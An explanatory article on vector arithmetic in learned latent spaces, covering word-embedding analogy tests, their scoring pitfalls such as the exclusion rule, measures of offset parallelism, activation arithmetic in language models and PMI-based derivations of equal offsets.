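# Linear directions in learned latent spaces: vector arithmetic in word embeddings, face generators and trained agents

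## What the equation claims

In machine learning, a direction is a fixed list of numbers along which one property of a network's inputs or outputs, such as the gender of a word or the width of a smile, appears to vary. The best-known example is the equation king − queen = man − woman, which researchers reported for the lists of numbers that language models learn for words. Others then looked for similar arithmetic in face generators, where adding a "smile" direction makes a face smile, and in trained agents, where subtracting a "cheese" vector makes a maze-solving program ignore the cheese.

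### The objects involved

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines them and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. Mathematicians call a list of numbers a vector. A vector with two entries marks a point on a sheet of paper. The vectors inside networks have hundreds or thousands of entries but follow the same arithmetic.

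An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word or other item, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors, so the words closest to "frog" in one widely used set include "frogs", "toad" and "lizard". Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A language model starts from the same embedding of "bank" in every sentence, but its activations a few layers later differ between "river bank" and "bank loan" because the network has combined it with information from the neighbouring words.

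An image generator is a network that produces pictures. Many face generators turn a vector of random numbers into a face, and a slightly different vector yields a slightly different face. These vectors form a latent space, which is a space of internal vectors from which a model produces its output. A policy network, or policy, maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. Given a picture of a maze, it might output 0.7 for up, 0.2 for right and 0.1 for the other actions combined.

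### The arithmetic

Vectors add and subtract entry by entry. Suppose a model has learned embeddings in which the first number happens to track royalty and the second maleness: man is (1, 4), woman (1, 1), king (5, 4) and queen (5, 1). The difference between two vectors is called an offset. King − queen is (5, 4) − (5, 1) = (0, 3), and man − woman is (1, 4) − (1, 1) = (0, 3), so the two offsets are equal.

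Adding queen to both sides of king − queen = man − woman, then subtracting man and adding woman, gives the equation's other familiar form, king − man + woman = queen. In numbers, (5, 4) − (1, 4) + (1, 1) = (5, 1). The two forms are equivalent, and if the equation fails, its two sides differ by the same vector in both forms. The four words sit at the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle), so the claim that pairs with the same relation have equal offsets is called the parallelogram rule. In real embeddings, the entries have no labels, and a gender direction, if there is one, usually combines many of them.

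Learned vectors also rarely land exactly on target, so a program has to search for the word closest to the computed point, its nearest neighbour. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the target (5, 1) and king (5, 4), a · b is 5 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 29 and the lengths are √26 and √41, so the cosine is 29 / (√26 × √41), or about 0.89. The cosine with the target is 0.83 for woman, 0.43 for man and 1 for queen, so queen is the nearest neighbour.

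Cosine ignores length, so the search can return the right word even when the offsets don't match. If queen moves to (10, 1) and the other words stay where they are, its cosine with the target is still above 0.99 and the search still returns it. But king − queen is now (−5, 3), which points 59 degrees away from man − woman.

### Where the parallelogram came from

The rule began as a theory of human thought. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people answer "A is to B as C is to what?" by taking the same step from C that leads from A to B, then choosing whatever lies nearest to the ideal point, C + B − A. They tested this on a map of 30 mammals made by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people how different the animals were and fitted the ratings into three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students ranked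 four possible answers to problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" They ranked the animal closest to the ideal point first 70.9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. In a later experiment, students learned three made-up animals purely through analogies, then rated how different these were from real animals. Their ratings were much as predicted from the map.

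According to Peterson, Chen and Griffiths in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), little work followed for decades, until word embeddings revived the idea. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took vectors from a network trained only to predict words in news text and found that king − man + woman came very close to queen. This time the coordinates did not come from people's similarity ratings, and the training task contained no analogies. The word2vec software, from the same year, made such vectors quick to produce.

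The parallelogram has fared less well as a theory of how people judge analogies. Peterson and colleagues found that people's judgements of how similar two relations are can depend on which relation comes first, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. This finding does not settle how well the rule describes the vectors themselves.

### Three claims

Writers often move from the equation to much larger claims. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats "vector arithmetic", "semantic directions" and "linear probes" as names for one broad observation, and makes that observation the basis for controlling a model's output. Several different claims could be true here, and it helps to name them separately.

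The geometric claim, known as the parallelogram rule, is that king − queen, man − woman, uncle − aunt and other such differences are all roughly the same vector.

The readability claim is that a linear probe can recover the property. A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained on a network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe is a classifier, it then compares the total with a threshold.

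The causal claim is that adding the direction changes the output in the intended way and changes little else. A steering vector is a vector added to a network's activations while the network runs, with the weights unchanged. Its coefficient is the number that multiplies it before it is added.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) drew nearly the same distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, using the terms subspace, measurement and intervention. They noted that it is not clear in advance how the three are related. Small examples show how one can hold without another.

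Equal offsets do not guarantee that a property is readable. Suppose four animals are placed on a scale of size, with puppy at 2, dog at 5, foal at 6 and horse at 9. Each adult is 3 above its young, but no cut-off separates adults from young because the foal is bigger than the dog. A property can also be readable without equal offsets. If queen is moved to (10, 1), a probe that checks whether the second number exceeds 2.5 still sorts all four words by gender correctly.

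A readable property may also be useless for control. If a network stored gender in two places but its later layers used only one copy, a probe could read gender perfectly from the unused copy even though adding a vector there would change nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a related failure in real language models, where steering has no effect because a concept is present in the activations but not aligned with the directions that affect the output. Probes can also pick up correlated properties. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly learn to detect men, and a steering vector made from its weights might then change both.

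The causal claim can be true even when the others are false. Suppose one entry of the activations is 0 on every ordinary input, but a large value there makes the later layers produce French. A probe trained on ordinary inputs could not use that entry to detect French, and no two ordinary inputs would differ in it. Adding 10 to the entry would still switch the output to French.

The "and little else" part of the claim fails when moving along the direction for one property also changes another. The two properties are then entangled, and sometimes the space has too few dimensions to avoid this. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If those are (1, 0) and (0, 1), any direction for the third concept has a component along at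 least one of them. A step along (0.7, 0.7), for example, changes both of the other properties by 0.7.

The obstacle can also lie in the subject matter. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023), Wang, Gui and colleagues edited single concepts in a text-to-image generator, changing a dog to a cat or a gloomy face to a smiling one. Their method assumes that each concept has its own separable effect on the picture. That assumption does not hold for sex across deer and humans, since male deer have antlers and men do not, and the edit failed in that test.

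*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a further reason, a mathematical one, to distinguish offsets from probes. An offset (1, 1) and a probe with weights (1, 1) point the same way. If we double the first entry of every activation and halve the weights that read it in the next layer, the network still computes the same function, provided the architecture permits the change. But the offset becomes (2, 1), and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores, so the two now point 37 degrees apart. In general, if an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, an offset v becomes Av and a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on a choice of units that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

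### What each kind of study can establish

An analogy test computes king − man + woman and checks which word is nearest to the result. Success over many pairs is evidence that offsets are roughly regular for the relations and vocabulary tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because queen could move a long way and still be the nearest word. The test also only does arithmetic on a stored table of vectors, so it doesn't show what a running network would do with an altered vector.

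A derivation starts from assumptions about the statistics of text or the form of the model and proves that some regularity must follow. It can explain why a pattern appears and when it should break down, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions. Park and colleagues studied how a language model chooses the next word. They proved that if pairs of output words share an offset direction, that direction gives the weights of an ideal probe. They also proved that a matching direction on the input side steers the target concept without changing independent concepts. A suitable redefinition of angle converts one direction into the other. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the proofs cover only the model's last layer, so they do not justify steering in the middle of the network.

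A probe can show that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the network may never use that information, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment with synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the network's task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. A probe can also fail because the researcher tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99 percent.

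Only an intervention tests the causal claim directly, and directions found by good probes often have less effect than expected when tested this way. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three language models, and in each one the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests part of the reason. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The ordinary probes evidently relied on directions that predict the concept but barely influence the output.

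An intervention is weak evidence without controls. Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect, and measuring other properties shows what else changed. The direction should also work on examples that were not used to find it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why the intervention mechanism should be checked first. Its author confirmed that a coefficient of zero reproduced the normal output exactly and that larger coefficients had larger effects, then tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct more often. None worked consistently on new questions. The tests were small, but the initial checks make it hard to blame the failure on a vector that never reached the output.

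Lee and colleagues stress that even a well-controlled success is evidence about only one model, layer, property and set of data. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the broader claim that networks represent every feature as a direction. A single straight line cannot pass through the days in order and return to Monday.

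## Analogy tests on word embeddings

Most of the evidence for equal offsets between words comes from analogy tests, which researchers have run on word embeddings since 2013. The results depend heavily on how the tests are scored.

### How the test works

A question has the form a : a* :: b : b*, read as "a is to a* as b is to b*", where b* is the answer that a program has to find. In man : woman :: king : queen, a is man, a* is woman and b is king. The program computes the point a* − a + b, compares it with the whole vocabulary and returns the word with the highest cosine:

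answer = argmax cos(x, a* − a + b), over all words x except a, a* and b

Here argmax means "the x that makes the cosine largest". The usual name for this method is 3CosAdd, because it comes down to adding and subtracting three cosines. For vectors of length 1,

cos(x, a* − a + b) = [cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)] / |a* − a + b|

and the denominator is the same for every x. The program is therefore looking for a word that is close to king, close to woman and far from man. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, listed the three cosines for the ten best answers. Queen has a cosine of 0.65 with king, 0.32 with woman and 0.17 with man, which gives it the top score of 0.71. "Kings" comes sixth. It has almost nothing in common with woman (0.06), but it is very close to king (0.71).

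The standard set of questions, often called the Google set, comes from the paper that introduced word2vec, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013). The set has 19,544 questions of 14 types. Five types, with 8,869 questions, are "semantic": common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male–female pairs such as brother : sister. The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are "syntactic", such as great : greater or walking : walked. The researchers wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so a list of 68 American cities produced about 2,500 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, so synonyms were errors.

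Vectors from an older recurrent network, the type of model used in the first report about king and queen, gave 24.6 percent accuracy on the questions. Word2vec's skip-gram method, which learns by predicting the words around each word, reached 53.3 percent after training on 783 million words. The largest skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of training text, reached 65.6 percent. Guessing would almost never have been correct, since the vocabulary had up to a million words. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using the offset of one pair, added about 10 percentage points. This suggests that each offset is a noisy version of something the pairs share.

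The set has 4,524 questions in the category for all capitals but only 506 in the one for gender, so a model could fail every gender question and lose less than 3 percentage points overall. The questions also reuse the same 905 words, each in at least two positions. Church wrote a solver that exploited this repetition and scored 98.7 percent.

### The exclusion rule

Popular accounts of the test tend to omit the last part of the formula, which excludes a, a* and b as answers. Mikolov and colleagues stated this rule in a parenthesis, and the standard software applies it by default. The motive is reasonable, since the four words of a traditional analogy are all different and a person would not answer "king" either. But Linzen (2016) pointed out in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that building this knowledge into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about the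 geometry of the vectors.

Linzen removed the rule and ran the Google set on vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. The nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93 percent of cases and a* in another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, did the same with the widely used Google News vectors, and accuracy dropped from 74 to 21 percent. Even the famous example failed, giving "man is to king as woman is to king". By Church's figures, queen's cosines with king, woman and man give it a score of 0.65 + 0.32 − 0.17 = 0.80. King has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it scores higher than queen unless its cosine with man exceeds its cosine with woman by more than 0.20.

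Contessi, Fosci and Psaila (2025) repeated the comparison with new word lists in *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 79 to 29 percent for capitals, from 81 to 11 percent for comparatives, from 39 to 10 percent for male–female pairs and from 68 to 5 percent for plural nouns. Even the lower figures include some trivially correct answers, because a pair could serve as its own example, and cats − cat + cat is exactly cats.

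One might guess that the offsets are simply too short to carry b to another word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that they are in fact about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their angle. For vectors of length 1, the right answer b* beats b only if

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of b* − b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds exactly when the cosine between them is above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation is about 0.3 for inflections such as plurals, and 0.2 or less for other groups of relations. Adding the offset usually moves b a long way, but towards a region with no words, and b remains the nearest word to the result.

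### "Man is to doctor"

The exclusion rule has had consequences outside the study of geometry. The analogy in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) became a standard illustration of gender bias in embeddings. So did "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which the same researchers used in a questionnaire as an example of a stereotype.

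Nissim and colleagues ran these queries with and without the rule. With it, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gave homemaker, "he is to doctor as she is to" gave nurse, and "man is to doctor as woman is to" gave gynecologist. Without it, the answers were computer programmer, doctor and doctor. The rule prevents the program from returning the one answer that an unbiased system would arguably give, so the absence of that answer is not evidence of bias.

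The answers without the rule are not evidence of fairness either. When 3CosAdd is allowed to return b, it does so for most questions, and it would probably return doctor whether or not the embeddings linked doctors with men. The query is also ambiguous, since gynecologist may rank near the top because a gynecologist's patients are women. The unrestricted program can still return a word other than b when the relation is strong enough. For example, it completes "man is to doctor as dog is to" with veterinarian.

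Other choices also affect the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues also developed a method that searches for pairs of nearby words whose offset is parallel to a given one, such as she − he. They kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded gynecologist, ranked 51,839th. When Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and the maximum distance between the paired words, the answer to the doctor query varied among nurse, midwife, doctors, gynecologist, nurse-midwife and woman.

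People also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 study of racial and religious bias whose researchers had accidentally entered their queries the wrong way round and still found answers that appeared to confirm the stereotypes. In a later version of that study, one word presented as an answer ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the result. They object to using analogies to measure bias, but they do not doubt that embeddings contain human biases, which researchers have measured in other ways.

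### How much the offset contributes

Restoring the exclusion rule raises the scores again, but then a program can often find the answer without using the offset. Linzen tested this with two simple baselines. One ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b, and the other returns the word closest to a* and b together. In one of the three sets of vectors, 3CosAdd averaged 60 percent over the 14 categories, the first baseline 24 percent and the second 31 percent. These shortcuts could therefore account for at most about half of the success, but the share varied greatly between categories. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular was right 70 percent of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, still gave 45 percent. For superlatives the baselines did poorly, so the offset contributed substantially to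 the score.

Comparing accuracy with the baselines can also change which vectors look best. Linzen's three sets of vectors differed in window size, the number of neighbouring words considered in training. The set with the narrowest window had the lowest accuracy, 53 percent, but it beat both baselines by the largest margin and so gave the strongest evidence of regular offsets.

Linzen then reversed the questions, and accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent for common capitals and from 69 to 17 percent for American cities. Accuracy should not change if the offset from Athens to Greece equals the one from Oslo to Norway, because the reverse offsets would then be equal too. The changes correlated with those in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72 across categories). Accuracy therefore depended on how many other words lay near the answer, as well as on the offset.

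Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) studied the effect of closeness in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. They sorted questions by word similarity and found that 3CosAdd did best when all three input words were close to each other and to the answer. Its accuracy declined steadily the less similar b and the answer b* were. Two other methods showed the same pattern. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) still lists this dependence as a known problem of the test, along with the tendency to return an input word.

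Two words that differ in only one respect should be close together, as king and queen would be if gender were their only difference. The objection is that a test can reward this closeness even when the pairs have no common direction. Rogers and colleagues give an example of errors that closeness cannot explain. They used ten pairs, each a verb and its "re-" form, to look for the matching form of "marry". Only apply : reapply led to "remarry". Tell : retell led to "betrothed", engage : reengage to "eloped", and appear : reappear to "marries". The distance from marry to remarry was the same every time, so the ten offsets must have differed, even though the prefix means nearly the same thing in all of them.

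An alternative method, LRCos, did much better than 3CosAdd. It trains a classifier to recognise words of the target type, such as words for women, and then picks the word of that type closest to king. LRCos performed just as well without the exclusion rule. So a relation can be recovered from the embeddings even when a single offset doesn't capture it.

### Which relations pass

Accuracy varies so much between relations that an overall figure is not very informative. With the exclusion rule, Church measured 91 percent for comparatives, 90 percent for plurals and 85 percent for family words such as uncle : aunt, but 43 percent for opposites, 35 percent for currencies and 29 percent for turning adjectives into adverbs. He also adapted 190 questions, such as audacious : boldness :: sanctimonious : hypocrisy, from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The program got 1 percent of these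 right, but this is not comparable with a student's score because students chose from five options, while the program had to search the whole vocabulary.

The Google set contains mostly easy relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka therefore compiled the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) in 2016, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, which yield 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (student : students), ten are derivations that form new words (home : homeless), ten concern knowledge of the world (Athens : Greece, dog : bark) and ten concern word meaning (sofa : couch, up : down). Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe, an embedding method based on how often words occur together. Its accuracy was 59 percent on inflections, 26 percent on world knowledge and 8 percent on derivations.

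The largest comparison is by Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*. They pooled 152,251 questions from four test sets to measure how much the arithmetic improved on plain similarity. They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The baseline was the correct word's rank among the neighbours of a* or b, whichever was better. The arithmetic raised the reciprocal rank by 0.42 for names such as countries and capitals, by 0.35 for inflections and by 0.11 for derivations. The average gain was zero for relations of word meaning, the largest group (95 categories).

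Male–female pairs were the main exception in that last group and showed a large gain. The best-known example of word arithmetic therefore comes from a relation on which it works unusually well. Finley and colleagues attribute the differences to how many context words distinguish the two members of a pair.

Some relations cannot follow the parallelogram rule in any embedding. If "opposite of" were a fixed offset, possible − impossible would equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have identical vectors. Relations that link many words to one have a similar problem. If every city had the same offset from its state, Los Angeles − California would equal San Diego − California, and the two cities would have identical vectors.

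Requiring a single correct answer also makes little sense for many relations. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to", for which den, savanna and zoo are all defensible answers.

### Are the offsets parallel?

Many of these criticisms concern the test, and a bad test can miss a real regularity or suggest one that isn't there. Fournier and colleagues therefore measured the offsets directly. Their simplest measure, the offset concentration score, is the mean cosine between all offsets of a relation. It is 1 if the offsets all point in the same direction and about 0 if they point in random directions.

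Embeddings can get a positive score without encoding a relation. If the names of countries lie in one region and those of capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even the wrong ones from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. To rule this out, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the true offsets with the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled offsets, so 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation.

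The table shows their results for word2vec vectors on BATS, next to the accuracy of 3CosAdd.

| Group of relations | Accuracy with the exclusion rule | Accuracy without it | Mean cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.539 |

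Shuffling the pairs was necessary because parallel offsets alone did not reliably indicate a real relation. Offsets between words from unrelated categories, such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs, were often more parallel than those of real relations. For world knowledge, mismatched categories had a mean cosine of up to 0.26, compared with 0.198 for the true pairs. Pairing consistency was 0.5, the expected value, for all the artificial relations and above 0.5 for all four real groups.

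This is the best evidence against the critics. A regularity remains after the controls, and it is substantial for inflections, where two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones 85 percent of the time. But it is much weaker than the parallelogram rule, under which offsets would be equal and have a cosine of 1. The observed averages are below 0.3. For world knowledge, the group that includes capitals, the correct pairing makes only a small difference on average. Removing the exclusion rule did not lower accuracy in this group, presumably because BATS contains questions such as snow : white :: sugar : white, in which the right answer is an input word.

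The two kinds of measurement also rank embeddings differently. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, scored only 36 percent on inflections in the standard test, about half as much as word2vec, but its pairing consistency of 0.924 was the highest of the six embeddings. Fournier and colleagues recommend replacing the analogy test with pairing consistency.

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, give the weaker regularity a geometric form. They propose that related pairs lie along parallel lines but need not be equally far apart:

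b* − b = ζ (a* − a)

where ζ is a number that can differ from case to case. If ζ is 1, the four words form a parallelogram, and otherwise they form a trapezoid. On BATS, the parallelogram rule recovered the right word for only 27 percent of questions, while pairing consistency was about 0.67 for word2vec, for GloVe and for a simpler method of their own. A shared direction is thus easier to defend than a shared offset. It would tell us which way to move from king, but not how far.

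### Comparison with human judgements

Peterson and colleagues also tested word embeddings against people's answers. Nearly 500 participants completed analogies such as wrench : toolbox :: goldfish : ?, with about 30 answers per question. On average, only about half of the answers to a question matched the most popular one. The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary by the parallelogram rule and, separately, by similarity to the third word.

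Both methods ranked human answers very high among two to three million words, but similarity alone, which ignores the first pair, matched the full range of answers slightly better. Where the two methods disagreed about an answer, similarity ranked it higher 54 percent of the time with word2vec and 57 percent with GloVe. The parallelogram may have been slightly better at predicting the most popular answer, but the difference was not significant. Linzen found a similar result for plurals, using an answer key instead of human answers.

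People might have relied on similarity because it takes less effort, so participants in a second experiment rated from 1 to 7 how alike the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the offsets predicted these ratings best for case relations, such as those between agents and their instruments (farmer : tractor, conductor : baton). It failed completely for words with similar meanings (car : auto), for contrasts (old : young) and for things paired with a quality they lack (harmony : discordant). Measuring the distance between the offsets instead of the angle improved the predictions for the last two, but no single measure worked for all relations.

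### Newer embeddings and language models

The word2vec vectors in most of these studies are more than ten years old, but newer models do not necessarily have more regular offsets. Fournier and colleagues also tested the input embeddings of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. With the exclusion rule, accuracy on inflections was 57 percent for BERT and 12 percent for GPT-2, against 69 percent for word2vec. On derivations, GPT-2 scored 36 percent, which was higher than word2vec. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven older and newer embedding models on BATS. The commercial models ADA and PaLM beat the older ones, but word2vec, GloVe and the sentence-embedding model SBERT often ranked above open-source language models. That study kept the exclusion rule, so a higher score could reflect tighter neighbourhoods, more regular offsets or both.

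A language model's activations, often called hidden states, contain much more than a word's meaning. For "boat" they may include its first letter, its spelling, its grammatical number and the words it rhymes with. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this extra information interferes with vector arithmetic, and tested the idea on Llama-2-7b, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

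They first gave the model each word at the end of a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and recorded the activations at the word's last position. The phrase clarifies ambiguous words. Without one, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" does not clearly refer to money on its own. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was nearest to the result. With the raw activations, this worked for 47 percent of the questions about capitals.

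Next they used parts of the model itself to filter the activations. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in a text to another. Earlier work by the group had found two kinds of copying head in this model: concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads copy its literal form. In each head, a matrix V selects what to copy and a matrix O writes it into the activations, so the product OV describes what the head passes on. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

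L = Σ O V

and multiplied every activation by L before doing the arithmetic. Because L is a fixed matrix, L(a*) − L(a) + L(b) equals L(a* − a + b). The landing point is therefore the same as before, seen through the filter. What changes is which differences count when the program looks for the nearest word.

Accuracy on capitals rose from 47 to 80 percent, about as high as when the researchers gave the model five examples and asked it for the answer. The concept heads also worked better for family words than the raw activations, the token heads or the sum of all heads. The token heads worked best for changes of spelling. They raised accuracy from about 30 to about 80 percent on questions such as code : coding :: dance : dancing, according to the project page by Feucht and colleagues.

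The arithmetic also needs only a small part of the space. When the researchers reduced L from 4,096 dimensions to its 256 strongest, accuracy did not drop. This supports their explanation that the relation occupies a subspace and that unrelated information in the rest of the space interferes with the search.

This test was stricter than the word2vec tests because the program could return the input words. Many of its errors were input words, so closeness to b alone could not produce a correct answer. The test was also easier, because the program searched only the words in the task's own list instead of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands. The researchers did not compare true pairs with shuffled ones, so part of the success could come from a general step from the region of countries to the region of capitals, where the program would pick Beijing because it is the capital most similar to China.

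Opposites failed again, as they must, and so did several relations that link many words to one, such as a letter and the words that begin with it. For comparatives, superlatives and adverbs, the selected heads did no better than the sum of all heads.

All of this arithmetic uses recorded activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found something similar inside a running model, GPT2-Medium. As Feucht and colleagues describe it, some of the model's later layers produce a "get capital" vector, and adding it to the activations for Poland leads the model to output Warsaw. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) cites the same kind of result for China. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the "get capital" vector may be the same as the filtered offset Athens − Greece, but they have not tested this.

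## Mathematical derivations of equal offsets

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other, so any regularity in the offsets must come from the statistics of the text, the training method or both. Most attempts to derive the parallelogram rule start from the same condition on word counts and differ in how they get from it to vectors with a few hundred entries.

### From word counts to offsets

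Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the fraction of words in the text that are x, and p(x, y) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words is x and y. If two words each make up a thousandth of a text, they would make up one in a million nearby pairs by chance. If they make up one in 100,000 instead, they co-occur ten times as often as expected, and their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. A PMI of 0 means they co-occur as often as expected by chance.

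The simplest word vector based on PMI is the list of a word's PMI with every word in the vocabulary. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, explains how such vectors could have equal offsets. Let p(χ | king) be the probability that a word near "king" is χ. Since PMI(king, χ) is log [p(χ | king) / p(χ)], the term p(χ) cancels when we subtract the vector for queen. The entry of king − queen for χ is therefore

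log [ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ]

and king − queen roughly equals man − woman if, for every word χ,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" proposed this ratio condition as the reason why vector arithmetic solves analogies. Both ratios should be close to 1 for words such as "sleep", "the" and "food", above 1 for "he" and "Henry", and below 1 for "she" and "dress". If "he" were four times as common near king as near queen, and four times as common near man as near woman, both offsets would have log 4 as their entry for "he". The condition is unlikely to hold exactly for every word. For example, "Elizabeth" is probably far more common near queen than near king, but only somewhat more common near woman than near man.

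Practical embeddings have far fewer entries than there are words. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec's skip-gram method still fits PMI implicitly when it uses negative sampling, which means training the model to tell each real pair of nearby words from k random pairs. The method learns two vectors per word, a word vector w and a context vector c for when the word appears as a neighbour. With a perfect fit,

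w · c = PMI(w, χ) − log k

where c is the context vector of χ. Mathematicians call this a factorisation, because it writes one large table of PMI values as the product of two narrower tables.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, used this formula to prove that the exact ratio condition and equal offsets are equivalent. Taking logarithms of the condition and replacing PMI with dot products gives

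c · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0

for every context vector c. The vector in square brackets is thus at right angles to all the context vectors. If these span the whole space, only the zero vector has that property, so the two offsets must be equal. The argument also works in reverse.

This proof requires an exact fit, which is generally impossible with 300 numbers per word and a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It also assumes the ratio condition without explaining why text should satisfy it.

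### Why a rough fit might be enough

In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) addressed why analogy arithmetic works even though the dot products of word vectors match PMI values only approximately. When they fitted dot products directly to PMI values from Wikipedia, the average error was 17 percent. Errors of that size could easily have produced wrong answers, because the formula that selects the answer to an analogy contains six dot products and the best answer usually beats the second best by a small margin.

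Their explanation begins with a model of how text arises. The topic of a text is a vector c of length 1 that drifts slowly in random steps. At each moment, the probability of word w is proportional to exp(c · w). Arora and colleagues assume that the word vectors are isotropic, which means that they have no preferred direction. The sum of exp(c · w) over the vocabulary, which turns the scores into probabilities, is then almost the same number Z for nearly every topic. Averaging over all topics gives

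log p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, v) ≈ |w + v|² / 2d − 2 log Z

where d is the number of dimensions. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(v) from log p(w, v) leaves

PMI(w, v) ≈ (w · v) / d

This links dot products to PMI for short vectors, a case that Levy and Goldberg's argument did not cover.

The next step assumes the ratio condition holds up to random noise. Every word χ in the vocabulary then gives one noisy equation for the offset king − queen, which has only d unknown entries. With far more equations than unknowns, solving for the offset by regression averages out much of the noise, but only if the noise is unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors. Arora and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n), where n is the number of words. For 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, the error would be about 15 times smaller. This may also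 be why low-dimensional vectors solve analogies better than very high-dimensional ones.

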